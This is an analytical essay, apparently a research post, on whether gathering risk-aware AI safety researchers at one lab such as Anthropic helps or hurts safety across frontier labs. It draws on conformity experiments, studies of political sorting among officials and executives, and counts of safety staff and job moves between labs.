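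Gathering careful researchers in one lab helps when a single mistake can ruin a lab's work and only one lab needs to succeed. Spreading them across labs helps when each lab has several layers of safeguards, any one of which can prevent a disaster, and every lab has to avoid one. In the other combinations of these conditions, where the researchers work makes no difference.

In the same example, replacing a less careful researcher with a careful one in O-ring work raises a lab's chance of safety by 36 percentage points if the other researcher is already careful, and by 20 points if not. In Swiss-cheese work, the gains are 4 and 20 points respectively. The complaint that Anthropic gains less from a recruit than another lab loses is therefore correct for Swiss-cheese work but not for O-ring work.

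AI safety includes both kinds of work. Inventing a reliable way to make AI systems do what their developers intend may require several difficult steps, all of them correct, and one success could serve every lab if the inventors publish the method. Both features favour concentrating researchers. Preventing the release of a dangerous model favours spreading them out, because every developer has to do it and a lab can use tests, monitoring and security measures that back each other up.

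Google DeepMind's approach to safety resembles the Swiss cheese model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes it in his newsletter *Import AI 407* (Clark, 2025) as layering enough measures to control the risk. The approach also assumes that AI will improve without sudden jumps from one model to the next. A sudden jump could defeat several layers at once, and each layer would then be less likely to catch what the others missed than in the table.

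Some safety jobs may depend less on having the best people. Garett Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* contrasts O-ring jobs with "foolproof" ones, in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker. If running a standard set of safety tests is foolproof work, a lab that loses its best tester to Anthropic can hire two mediocre ones. The lab loses some money, but its models need not be less safe.

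The commenter who introduced these terms added that someone who thinks safety is an O-ring process might be less excited about working at any frontier lab. This makes sense, because on that view one very weak department would make a careful researcher's work at the company useless.

### Which company is easier to change?

One commenter on Xu's post went further than the objection that Google DeepMind is too large and bureaucratic to change. The commenter, who had spent at least tens of hours learning about the culture of both companies and trying to influence it, thought Google DeepMind was "just too intractably far gone". In the commenter's view, it had too many people and moving parts, and too small a proportion of its people shared the commenter's concerns.

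This commenter thought that Anthropic's safety culture was also not good enough, but was close enough that people might still fix it, and that Anthropic might become "the one actually good scaling lab" (a scaling lab is a frontier lab). The commenter thought having at least one such lab would be good for the world, but found it hard to explain why.

The missing explanation matters because one good lab does not by itself stop a bad one. The good lab could invent safety methods for others to use, set standards, or give governments credible warnings, but each of these requires somebody outside the lab to respond.

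The commenter said Anthropic would show it had passed the threshold if it gave up some of its public standing to explain why the danger is hard to remove, and had explicit plans to argue, in some circumstances, for governments to shut down frontier development worldwide for 20 years or more. This is a demanding standard for a critical mass, because it requires enough people to make a company argue against its own business.

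Google DeepMind's staff were friendlier to Xu. One, from the new Bay Area team, hoped readers would consider joining. In another reply, a staff member invited people to join the company's alignment team and said it was important for all labs to have good safety teams. Neither reply addressed a commenter's charge that the company was too big to change, though the commenter recognised that confidentiality might prevent staff from giving a convincing answer.

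Others made a more substantive defence. One said that research is valuable wherever people do it, especially if they publish it, and that a few more researchers at Google DeepMind would not worsen the race between companies. Another thought most people overestimated Anthropic's lead on safety, and credited Google DeepMind with doing more work on international coordination and with engaging publicly with arguments that AI could be disastrous. But this commenter also had the impression that Google was neutral towards or against SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, while Anthropic eventually said that the bill's benefits outweighed its costs.

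The argument from size has weakened since 2024, because Anthropic has grown to thousands of employees. A deeper problem is that the company easiest to influence may also be the one that least needs influencing. If Anthropic would have run a safety test anyway, persuading it to do so achieved nothing. A researcher with a 2% chance of changing a reckless decision at a large company could do more good than one with a 50% chance of improving a decision that was already fairly sensible.

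Some influence also comes from outside the labs. In the discussion of *Hot take*, one person argued that the head of a regulator can set policy more directly than a mid-level executive at a company. Another said they worked at Google DeepMind and had been influenced by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Large labs may therefore be more open to persuasion than their size suggests.

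### Standards for other labs to copy

A single careful lab can also affect its rivals by showing them what is possible. Carlsmith lists several things frontier labs are unusually well placed to do, including setting an example of good industry practice, sharing research on how to make the latest models safe, and publishing demonstrations of alarming behaviour by models. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, but he is wary of relying on this when it would be very costly to its business.

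The clearest example is the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and to halt development if it finds dangers it cannot handle. In one sense the strategy worked, since Anthropic, a lab with many risk-aware staff, pioneered these policies with METR and other labs then adopted their own.

But the copies were weaker. *Have we already lost*, an early 2026 essay by someone who worked on the original idea, describes Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's policies as the next best, but says they are substantially less strict about when a company may continue deploying a model. Many companies' policies did not mention ending deployment, and the essay says it is plausible that xAI had already broken its own policy. Anthropic had also loosened its policy by then.

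Rivals' copies of safety policies may be weak partly because risk-aware researchers have gathered at safety-focused labs. A rival can copy a policy's text quickly, but someone at that company has to argue for the strict version, notice when managers ignore it, and object. Safety-branded labs tend to recruit the people who would do this. Standards set by one lab therefore work better when other labs have staff who advocate for them, and gathering too many of these people in one lab could improve the standards but make other labs less likely to follow them. However, commercial pressure could also have weakened the copies, even at labs that kept all their risk-aware staff.

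### Carlsmith's decision

When Joe Carlsmith explained in November 2025 why he was joining Anthropic, he weighed the downsides of concentrating safety researchers in one lab. He thought it could make people reluctant to criticise the company, produce groupthink and unhealthy competition for status, and take people who would be more useful elsewhere. It could also leave the safety community too exposed to a "particular point of failure".

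In the three-lab example, 240 of the 300 risk-aware people work at one company, which makes it a point of failure. If its leaders make a serious mistake that their staff do not catch, the mistake misdirects four-fifths of the risk-aware people at once. *Have we already lost* estimates that Anthropic employed a majority of the field's safety talent by 2026, after adjusting for skill. The essay does not consider this clearly bad. If the best plan is to help Anthropic win so that it can use safer but less competitive methods, most of the talent would have to go there. But the concentration is harmful if the company is wrong about key questions, reasons in ways that protect its profits or status, or cannot use additional people efficiently.

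Groupthink would undermine the Swiss-cheese defence as well, because ten reviewers who share a blind spot would all miss the same problems. Carlsmith had heard complaints that Anthropic's staff were overconfident about how far the company would put safety ahead of ordinary commercial incentives, but he found this hard to judge from outside. Mikhail Samin was blunter, telling Anthropic's employees in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* to stop deferring to Dario Amodei on politics.

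Anthropic has at least one formal safeguard, its Alignment Stress-Testing team. In *evhub's Shortform*, Evan Hubinger said that a core responsibility of the team was to look for places where the company might be making safety mistakes, and he asked outsiders for suggestions. This was sensible, because people who all passed the same culture interview may have trouble noticing what others in that culture overlook.

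Carlsmith joined anyway, mainly because of the job. Anthropic wanted him to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how it should behave. He thought this work suited him unusually well and would be notably better for him to do there than elsewhere. He also expected to learn a lot from seeing frontier development up close. He saw some benefits in gathering safety researchers in one lab, such as having more colleagues with a similar focus, but most of his reasons would have been just as good if Anthropic had employed very few people like him.

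Readers disagreed about whether this was enough. One said the post read like "a full justification for not working at Anthropic", and thought Carlsmith could achieve more by working towards an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith simply gave the objections and responses different weights.

Carlsmith and his critics were discussing one person's choice, but choices that are good for each person can together distribute researchers badly across labs. Each recruit gets a better job and like-minded colleagues, while much of the loss falls on the lab they would otherwise have joined. If 100 researchers in a row reason as Carlsmith did, each can correctly decide that one more person adds little to the concentration of safety researchers, even though together they increase it greatly.

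## Experiments and field studies of dissent in other organisations

Psychologists and economists have measured two things that the models above leave out: how many allies an objector needs, and how readily people leave a workplace whose leaders they disagree with. Their subjects were students, civil servants and company executives. Nobody has run the same tests at a frontier lab, where the staff are richer, harder to replace and more heavily invested in their employer.

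### What one ally does

Solomon Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes groups of seven to nine male students who compared the lengths of lines and called out their answers in turn. Only one student in each group was a real subject. The experimenter had told the others to give the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. People judging without this pressure made mistakes less than 1% of the time.

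The 123 subjects accepted the wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter never did, and a few nearly always did. Many of those who gave in suspected that the others were blindly following whoever had spoken first, but went along anyway.

Subjects made errors 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but the rate barely rose after that, even with 15 opponents. A worried engineer may therefore feel about as much pressure in a meeting with three unconcerned colleagues as in a meeting with 15.

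Subjects made only a quarter as many errors when one other person gave the right answers. Errors also fell, to 9%, when a dissenter chose a line that was even further from the truth than the majority's choice. An engineer who thinks a launch is dangerous may therefore find it easier to object if a colleague is already complaining that the product is slow.

These results favour spreading risk-aware researchers out, though less clearly than they first seem to. For an objector to have a risk-aware ally, a team needs at least two risk-aware members, and in the earlier calculation sorting barely changed the total number of such teams. But it put nearly all of them at the safety-branded lab and cut the number at each of the other two labs from about 26 to three or four.

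Asch also tested what happens when someone loses an ally. In one version, a partner gave correct answers for six rounds, during which 18 of 27 subjects stayed completely independent. The partner then joined the majority, and the subjects began to give in about as often as people who had never had a partner. In another version, the partner left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean. Errors also rose after the partner left, but by less.

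A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic resembles the partner who left for an appointment, because colleagues know that the researcher has not changed sides. On this evidence, a lab may lose more dissent when a worried researcher comes to agree with management than when one resigns. However, the experiment lasted minutes, and an absent colleague's encouragement may not last for months.

The students also had nothing at stake and were judging lines they could plainly see. AI researchers disagree about questions with no obvious answer, so it can be reasonable for them to defer to colleagues. An ally can make objecting less embarrassing but cannot protect the objector's unvested shares, so having one ally would probably help a researcher with a fortune at risk less than it helped the students.

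### A committed quarter

The ally in those experiments helped one person hold out against a group, but it takes more people to change what the group does. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs of members saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who kept using a different name whatever their partners did.

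In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and they failed each time to get the group to switch to the new name. By the last round, an average of only 6% of the other members were using it. In the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the other members in each group switched. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

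Centola and colleagues explain the jump with a model in which people remember the names their recent partners used and choose the one their next partner is most likely to use. Suppose someone remembers 12 partners and switches once at least seven of them have used the new name. If only the confederates use it, the chance of meeting that threshold is about 0.07% when confederates are 15% of the group, but 1.4% when they are 25%. Each person who switches then makes the next switch more likely. In the model, the tipping point for large groups is 24.3% when people remember 12 partners.

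This result is the best experimental support for gathering risk-aware researchers in one place. A quarter of a ten-person team rounds up to three people, and in the earlier calculation sorting produced far more teams with three risk-aware members than spreading did. If risk-aware researchers made up 10% of every lab, their share would be well below that of the smallest minority that succeeded in the experiment.

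The evidence that a tipping point exists is much stronger than the evidence that it lies at 25%. Centola and colleagues do not expect that figure to hold everywhere, and earlier theoretical and observational estimates ranged from 10% to 40%. The threshold is higher when people have longer memories. The subjects' only reason to prefer one name to another was also that others were using it, whereas a lab's managers have commercial reasons to launch a model and will not set those aside because a quarter of the staff would like a delay.

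The experiment probably applies better to habits that employees maintain among themselves, such as whether engineers report odd behaviour in a model before moving on to the next task. Even there, a researcher who hopes for promotion may be less stubborn than a confederate following instructions. A committed minority can also weaken caution. If a quarter of Anthropic's staff firmly wanted to build faster, they might overturn a cautious habit.

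### When everyone already agrees

The studies discussed so far looked at groups that included dissenters. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) is a study of groups that had few. The researchers brought together 63 people from two Colorado cities, Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Participants discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples with others from their own city.

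After the discussions, the liberals were more liberal on all three subjects and the conservatives were more conservative. Members of the same group also agreed with each other more than before.

After the more worried researchers leave a lab, those who remain may likewise talk each other into being even less worried. This is an argument for spreading risk-aware researchers across developers. The same effect applies to Anthropic, whose employees might talk each other into taking the dangers of AI more seriously, but also into greater confidence that Anthropic is the right company to build it.

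The experiment had only 63 participants. It also had no mixed groups, so it cannot show how much of the shift came from like-mindedness and how much from discussion of any kind. AI researchers also get evidence that the Colorado groups did not. A test in which a model deceives its users could interrupt a drift towards complacency, and researchers can read what people at other labs think. Researchers' shares in their employers probably make the drift worse, because people whose savings depend on a company have a reason to welcome arguments that its work is safe.

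### Who leaves after an election

Every new American president takes over a workforce that includes many people who voted for someone else. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, used the records of 3.5 million civilian employees from 1988 to 2011 to see who left. They excluded the president's appointees, nearly all of whom leave anyway.

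Their theory is that officials care about pay, about policy and about having a say in it. Suppose that an agency's leaders want policy L, an official wants policy P, and the official's influence is α, from 0 for none to 1 for complete control. The official's unhappiness with policy is then proportional to

(1 − α)²(L − P)².

An official whose influence falls from 0.5 to 0 becomes four times as unhappy, even if the leaders' preferences stay the same. People who have lost influence should therefore be the most likely to leave.

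The results largely fit. Roughly 7,000 career senior executives work just below the political appointees. Their annual departure rate rose from 7.7% to 9.3% in a president's first year, or about 110 extra people. Among all employees, departures fell very slightly. The managers just below the senior executives also tended to stay, and Bolton and colleagues suggest they were hoping for the vacant jobs.

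Disagreement with the president added to these departures. In agencies that agreed with the president and were high on the agenda, about 20% of senior executives left over three years without a change of president. In agencies whose mission clashed with the president's views and which were low on the agenda, the estimate rises to 26% for a period that began with a new president. After the third year, the effect of a clash faded and sometimes reversed. This is mild evidence against a long chain of departures, each causing the next, although Bolton and colleagues point out that more compatible people may have replaced those who left.

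Their measure of disagreement is weak because it describes the agency and not the person, and an official at a liberal agency may be conservative. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, dealt with this by matching personnel records to voter registrations for almost two million federal employees between 1997 and 2019. The share of Democrats among political appointees was 49 percentage points higher under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones, but the share in the career civil service hardly changed. They too found extra departures among senior executives, but only around the end of the Obama administration.

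So most officials who disagreed with the president stayed, but they did not necessarily object. Bolton and colleagues cite earlier research on the Reagan years, when many officials stayed and either resisted the president's policies or quietly carried them out.

Frontier labs will probably lose more dissenters than the civil service does. Civil servants have protected jobs, and those who dislike a president can wait for the next one. A researcher who disagrees with Sam Altman has no scheduled change of leader to wait for, and may have a better offer from Anthropic. Unvested shares are a reason to stay, but usually only until they vest. Labs also hire more like a president choosing appointees than like the civil service, since managers can favour people who share their views.

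If the pattern among senior officials holds at the labs, departures would hurt Anthropic's rivals more than their small number suggests. The first to leave would be people who recently had some influence over decisions, and their jobs would go to colleagues who had chosen to stay under the new leadership.

### Sorting among executives

Company executives are closer to AI researchers in pay and also hold shares in their employers. *The Political Polarization of Corporate America* (Fos, Kempf and Tsoutsoura, 2022) matched the top executives of about 1,500 large American companies to voter records from 2008 to 2022. Two executives from the same party were 22% more likely to work at the same company, after allowing for similarities such as age and race.

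Executives whose political party was in the minority on their team were 2.6 percentage points more likely than their teammates to leave in a given year. The average departure rate was 10.9%. If these executives leave at 13.5% a year, about 56 out of 100 would remain after four years, compared with 63 at the average rate. The comparison is between members of the same team in the same year, so a company's general troubles cannot explain the difference. Some of the recorded departures were executives who had only dropped out of their company's top earners, but in a random sample of 100, 85 had left.

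The effect was more than four times larger after 2016 than before. It was also stronger on teams with a larger majority, as evaporative cooling would predict. To find out why, Fos and colleagues examined executives' trades in their own companies' shares around presidential elections. Democrats and Republicans at the same company differed in how readily they sold in 2016 and 2020, but not in 2008 or 2012. They seem to have disagreed about what the election result meant for the business, and greater disagreement was associated with a larger gap in departures.

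New hires also increasingly matched the team's majority, so they did not restore the balance. The growing share of Democrats among executives in general should have made top teams more mixed, but in a later version of the paper, Fos and colleagues calculated that sorting cancelled 74% of this effect. Similarly, training more risk-aware researchers may do little for Meta or xAI if most of them go to Anthropic.

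This study is the strongest evidence that high pay and shareholdings do not prevent sorting. But party membership is an imperfect stand-in for views about AI risk. A Republican and a Democrat can run a supermarket chain without discussing abortion, while colleagues at an AI company who disagree about whether AI could kill everyone will have trouble avoiding the subject. Departures over AI risk might therefore be more common than these figures imply.

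Some dissenters also leave because their employer pushes them out. Fos and colleagues say in a summary of their research that the departures of politically mismatched chief executives were more likely to be involuntary. A lab that pushes out its objectors would have lost them even if Anthropic did not exist.

People also differ in how they respond to being outnumbered. McCombs School of Business' *Political Misfits in the Workplace* describes research by Sekou Bermiss and Rory McDonald, who used political donations to identify people at private equity firms whose politics differed from their colleagues'. Outnumbered conservatives left sooner, but outnumbered liberals were less likely to leave than liberals who fitted in. Some risk-aware researchers may likewise stay because they are outnumbered.

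Personal ties to a leader can also keep dissenters from leaving. The Strategic Management Society's *Incoming CEOs' political views may drive director departure in a firm* summarises a study of company directors, who tended to leave when a chief executive with opposing politics arrived. They were less likely to leave if they had already worked with the new chief executive. A lab that wants to keep its worried researchers might therefore do better to offer them regular contact with its leaders than more money. The comparison is limited, though, because directors usually have other jobs and can leave a board fairly easily.

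### Disagreeing and staying

Spreading risk-aware researchers across labs would leave many of them working for leaders they disagree with, which may affect how well they work. Spenkuch and colleagues studied this among procurement officers, who choose contractors and monitor their work. They used data on about 1.1 million contracts and 15,187 officers to compare the same officer's contracts under presidents of the officer's own party and under other presidents.

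The average contract went over its initial cost by 18.6%. When the officer and the president belonged to different parties, the overrun was about 1.1 percentage points higher, a 6% increase. The effect came mainly from contracts worth at least $25,000, where the officer's effort and judgement probably matter more. Both Democratic and Republican officers did worse under the other party's president.

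The officers did not receive harder contracts under presidents they opposed, and their careers did not suffer. The most likely explanation is lower morale. In a large survey, federal employees reported working harder and identifying more with their organisation's mission when their own party held the White House.

This favours concentration, and it fits Besley and Ghatak's model, in which sharing an employer's mission works like an extra bonus. But the effect is small, and a 6% larger overrun does not mean an officer did 6% less work. The effect may be even smaller at a lab, where valuable shares give researchers a financial reason to work hard that procurement officers lack.

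The effect on safety also depends on what kind of work suffers. If a safety researcher at Meta becomes demoralised and tests a model less thoroughly, safety suffers. But a worried engineer there who puts slightly less effort into making the model more powerful does not harm safety and may even help it. The case for concentration is therefore stronger for safety staff than for risk-aware researchers who work on capabilities.

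Disagreement may do more damage among the people who run a company. *Political alignment in entrepreneurial teams* examined 1,125 American start-ups and found that founders tended to team up with people who shared their politics, and that start-ups with politically mixed teams were more likely to shut down. Perhaps mixed teams quarrelled more, but founders who choose partners with different politics may also differ from other founders in ways that affect survival. A company's survival also doesn't show that it acts safely, since a united team may carry out a bad plan more efficiently.

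### Misconduct and bad news

No study appears to have tested the worry about Anthropic's rivals directly, by following organisations after their dissenters left and counting the accidents or abuses that came next. The closest evidence comes from an earlier draft of *The Political Polarization of Corporate America*, which reported that share prices fell when companies announced the departure of executives whose politics differed from their colleagues'. Investors apparently thought these departures were bad for the company. But share prices reflect expected profits, and a lab that skips a safety test may be more profitable for a while.

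There is better evidence on misconduct in organisations where the supervisors and the boss agree. Lee, Lee and Nagarajan (2014), in *Birds of a feather*, studied 2,695 American companies from 1996 to 2009. Independent directors are board members from outside the company whose duties include supervising the chief executive. Where they shared the chief executive's political leanings, companies were less profitable, less likely to dismiss a chief executive who performed badly, and more likely to commit accounting fraud.

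The Conference Board's *When the Board Agrees with the CEO's Politics, Oversight Suffers* (2014) reports a modest increase in fraud, 3% for a small increase in political similarity, with the strongest effects on small boards that met the chief executive often. This favours spreading risk-aware researchers across developers, since people who agree with a leader seem to supervise that leader less strictly. It is also a warning for Anthropic, whose staff agree with their leaders about the company's mission more than most employees do.

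*Similarity Breeds Trust* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that agreement is always harmful. A 2022 version of the research found signs that chief executives tell a board more bad news when its independent directors share their politics. Companies with such boards had a lower risk of a sudden crash in their share price. They were also more likely to sell acquisitions that investors had disliked from the start, and to admit that assets had lost value. The benefits depended partly on strong shareholders, who could stop a friendly board from protecting the chief executive.

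Both sets of findings can be right, because a friendly board may hear about a problem sooner and still be slower to punish anyone. At a lab whose managers regard safety staff as opponents, a lone objector may never learn about the test result that would justify objecting. Anthropic's managers may be more open with employees who share their worries, but those employees cannot dismiss the chief executive, as a board of directors can.

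## Counts of safety researchers and their moves between labs

The executives and officials in those studies had voter records, but AI researchers leave no comparable record of how worried they are. People studying sorting at the labs have instead counted safety staff, research papers and job changes. Estimates of Anthropic's share of the field range from about 6% to 55%, mostly because they cover different groups.

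### The 55% estimate

The highest figure comes from a 2026 online exchange about effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated AI risk as a leading cause. One participant wrote that more than half of the movement's "talent-weighted" safety people worked at Anthropic. When someone else doubted this, especially if the count included non-technical people, the participant replied that they had made spreadsheets over the years, had checked the number with several others, and currently guessed about 55%. Listing organisations and their full-time safety staff had given a share well above 50%, but the participant thought this was an overcount.

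The participant did not share the spreadsheets in the exchange, so readers could not check the names or the weights. The weights greatly affect the result. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 safety people work at Anthropic, which is 30% by headcount. Anthropic's weighted share is 56% (900 out of 1,600) if each of them counts as much as three people elsewhere, and 46% if each counts as much as two. The weighting could also be circular if the counter treats a job at Anthropic as a sign of talent.

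The estimate leaves out risk-aware researchers with no ties to effective altruism. *Have we already lost* reached a similar conclusion about the whole field, but the two estimates may not be independent, since the 55% figure had already circulated in the field.

Even an exact share would not show where these people would otherwise have worked, but previous jobs give a rough clue. In a separate exchange about which organisations had used up the field's experienced people, one contributor named 30 technical safety researchers at Anthropic from memory. Of the 30, 21 had spent years on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine had worked on safety at universities or nonprofits. The contributor expected to be wrong about roughly two of them.

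The 21 make up 70% of the list, so a first guess for s, the share of Anthropic's risk-aware researchers who would otherwise be at other frontier labs, is 0.7. If Anthropic has 200 such researchers, the other labs would be missing 140 before any replacement. The true share could easily be lower, because some former OpenAI staff had already left before they joined Anthropic and might never have gone back to a frontier lab. It could also easily be higher, because some of the nine from universities and nonprofits might have joined Google DeepMind if Anthropic had not existed. A list made from memory also over-represents well-known people and leaves out newcomers, for whom Anthropic may have been the first job in the field.

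### Headcounts of safety staff

The lowest figure comes from a September 2025 tally of the whole field, which lists about 620 people working full-time on technical safety and about 490 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same compiler estimated 400 in total in 2022. The technical list includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta. Anthropic has 6% of everyone on the technical list and 44% of the 90 people listed at these four labs.

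The numbers for the labs are almost certainly too low. The compiler estimated them partly from the labs' published research and counted only teams that worked full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. When a reader was surprised by the small numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the compiler agreed that they might be underestimates. If someone could name 30 experienced safety researchers at Anthropic from memory, the company probably employed more than ten others.

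Olson's newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) gives a very different picture. According to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The summary also puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. If these numbers belong to the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have only about 170 between them, and OpenAI has more safety staff than Anthropic.

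The count of OpenAI's safety staff rose from 15 to 200 in six months, more likely because the definition broadened than because the staff grew that much. Mentat could not find such a definition, but points out that alignment research, attacking a model to find its weaknesses, content moderation and policy are different jobs. Someone who stops people from using ChatGPT for fraud does useful safety work but may have no particular fear of a catastrophe, so a lab could have many safety staff and few risk-aware researchers.

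Published research gives a third ranking. For a 2026 dataset, a language model classified every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019 and identified 2,328 as being on AI safety. Far more of these papers had an author from Google DeepMind than from Anthropic.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time technical safety staff, September 2025 tally | 40 | 15 | 30 |
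| Safety staff, Olson's count as summarised | about 170, shared with Google DeepMind | about 200 | about 170, shared with Anthropic |
| Conference papers on safety, 2019–2026 | 51 | 74 | 107 |

Counting papers puts Anthropic at a disadvantage, because it did not exist in 2019 and because the dataset leaves out blog posts and reports, which make up much of the field's work. Still, the counts are hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly all safety research happens at Anthropic. They also show that the pool of possible replacements is growing. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were connected to an organisation or funder that specialises in safety. In 2026 only 150 of 954 were, so most of the growth has come from researchers outside the established safety community. Some of them could fill vacant posts at other labs, although writing a paper on safety does not mean they would object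 to a risky launch.

Counts at small organisations also depend on who is considered a safety researcher. Someone who hires for METR said that only two or three of its employees had worked full-time on technical safety before joining. A reader recognised 14 people on the staff list who had been part of the safety community for years, as students, grantmakers or researchers. Both counts were probably right by their own definitions.

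The counts make it likely that Anthropic has the largest group of researchers who fear a catastrophe, but they do not show that it has most of them. The counts are more consistent for xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

### Which way engineers move

Data on job changes are better, because many people list their employers on LinkedIn. SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to compare moves in each direction between pairs of labs. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

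These ratios do not show how many people moved. A ratio of eight to one could mean eight departures and one arrival, or 800 and 100. SignalFire also did not say whether it had adjusted for company size. If it had not, and OpenAI had four times as many engineers as Anthropic, a ratio of eight to one would mean that an engineer at OpenAI was only twice as likely to switch as one at Anthropic.

SignalFire's retention figures show a smaller gap. Two years after joining, 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. DeepMind's non-compete terms may have helped it keep staff. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the Anthropic figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023. Meta's figure covers the whole company because its AI lab has no separate LinkedIn profile, and xAI was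 too new to include.

The firm's next annual report, SignalFire (2026), gives no new figures for moves between labs. The best update comes from the data company Zeki, which tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that 25% of the people who left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

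Anthropic was narrowly the most popular destination, ahead of Meta. Meta would be a strange second choice if fear of a catastrophe were driving most of these departures, since the Future of Life Institute gave it an overall grade of D+ and Anthropic a C+. Current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan more ordinary reasons for leaving: large cash offers, low morale, frustration over Google's place in the AI race and the chance to own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before they went public. Tighter rules on publishing research may also have put people off.

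Zeki also found that Anthropic hired 22 people in 2025 for every one who left. The ratio was 5.7 to one at OpenAI and three to one at Meta, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was about two to one at Google DeepMind. These ratios partly reflect how fast each company is growing. If two companies each lose ten people, but one hires 220 and the other hires 20, their ratios are 22 to one and two to one. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, compared with 27% at Google DeepMind.

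### Why engineers are a poor proxy for worried engineers

Counts of all engineers' moves are a good proxy for moves by risk-aware engineers only if both groups change jobs for the same reasons. SignalFire attributed Anthropic's appeal to its autonomy, flexible work, lack of office politics and popular product, and did not mention safety. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, added that the company's commitment to safety seemed to have attracted some engineers. A new company with a respected founder can evidently recruit from OpenAI without Anthropic's reputation for safety, since Nolan also reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, took 20 OpenAI employees to her start-up before announcing it.

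The effect on the remaining workforce depends on whether the leavers were more worried than the people who stayed. A lab with 1,000 employees, 100 of them risk-aware, might lose 80 people to Anthropic. If eight of the 80 are risk-aware, the lab has lost some potential objectors, but risk-aware employees still make up 10% of its staff. If 40 are, their share falls to 6.5%. SignalFire's ratio would be the same in both cases.

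Total hiring at Anthropic is even less informative, because much of it is now commercial. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of the company's openings in a year. A new salesperson at Anthropic may have come from a software company that had no influence over dangerous AI.

One advantage of the engineering data over counts of safety staff is that they include people who worry about AI while working on capabilities, as Jacob Coxon did. A better dataset would link each move to an earlier sign of the person's views, such as a signature on a public letter.

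### Who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2020 and 2021

The number of safety staff who left OpenAI for Anthropic depends on how safety staff are defined. In 2022, an OpenAI researcher disputed the common claim that nearly all of OpenAI's safety team had left for Anthropic. The researcher counted the members of the Reflection team, the main group working on alignment at OpenAI apart from interpretability. Of the seven people on the team when Anthropic split off, four were still at OpenAI and none was at Anthropic.

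Readers objected that the tally was accurate but misleading. One compiled a longer list from public information and warned that it was incomplete and that nobody should draw strong conclusions from it. The list names 13 people who went from OpenAI to Anthropic, including one who had only been a consultant at OpenAI. The table counts them under successively broader definitions.

| Who counts | Number who went to Anthropic |
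|---|---|
| The Reflection team | 0 of 7 |
| Also the head of interpretability and another technical safety researcher | 2 |
| Also Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had overseen safety work as executives | 4 |
| Also three members of the policy team | 7 |
| Also engineers and researchers who worked on larger models | 13 |

The narrowest definition is the least useful for judging what OpenAI lost because it leaves out Dario Amodei. As vice president of research, he had led much of OpenAI's work on capabilities and could influence decisions that a member of a seven-person team could not. The broadest definition may include engineers who left out of loyalty to him or interest in a new company, rather than concern about risk. Converting the count of 13 to a percentage would require knowing how many risk-aware people OpenAI employed at the time.

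The split provides anecdotal support for evaporative cooling. According to one reader, who said they might be "totally wrong", people concerned about safety became much less hopeful about safety research at OpenAI once Dario Amodei was leaving. Some followed him to Anthropic, but others joined the nonprofit Redwood Research or set up on their own, as did Paul Christiano, who led the Reflection team. If this is right, OpenAI lost more safety researchers because of Amodei's departure than Anthropic hired. But these researchers might have left even if he had gone to a university, so Anthropic may not have caused the whole loss.

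OpenAI also found replacements. It hired Jan Leike to lead the alignment team, along with Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both worked on the future of AI and its risks. The reader who compiled the list of departures did not record new hires as carefully, so the net change is unknown. Leike's arrival shows that OpenAI could still recruit a prominent risk-aware researcher despite having a safety-branded competitor, at least in 2021. He stayed for about three years, until the departures of 2024.

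### What a survey would have to ask

A survey could avoid the trouble with job titles by asking researchers what they believe, but no published survey appears to compare views on AI risk across frontier labs. The Future of Life Institute sends the companies a questionnaire with sections on whistleblowing, testing and safety teams, but the companies answer it themselves. For example, OpenAI's reply to a question about keeping advanced AI under control describes its official plans, not how many of its engineers find them convincing.

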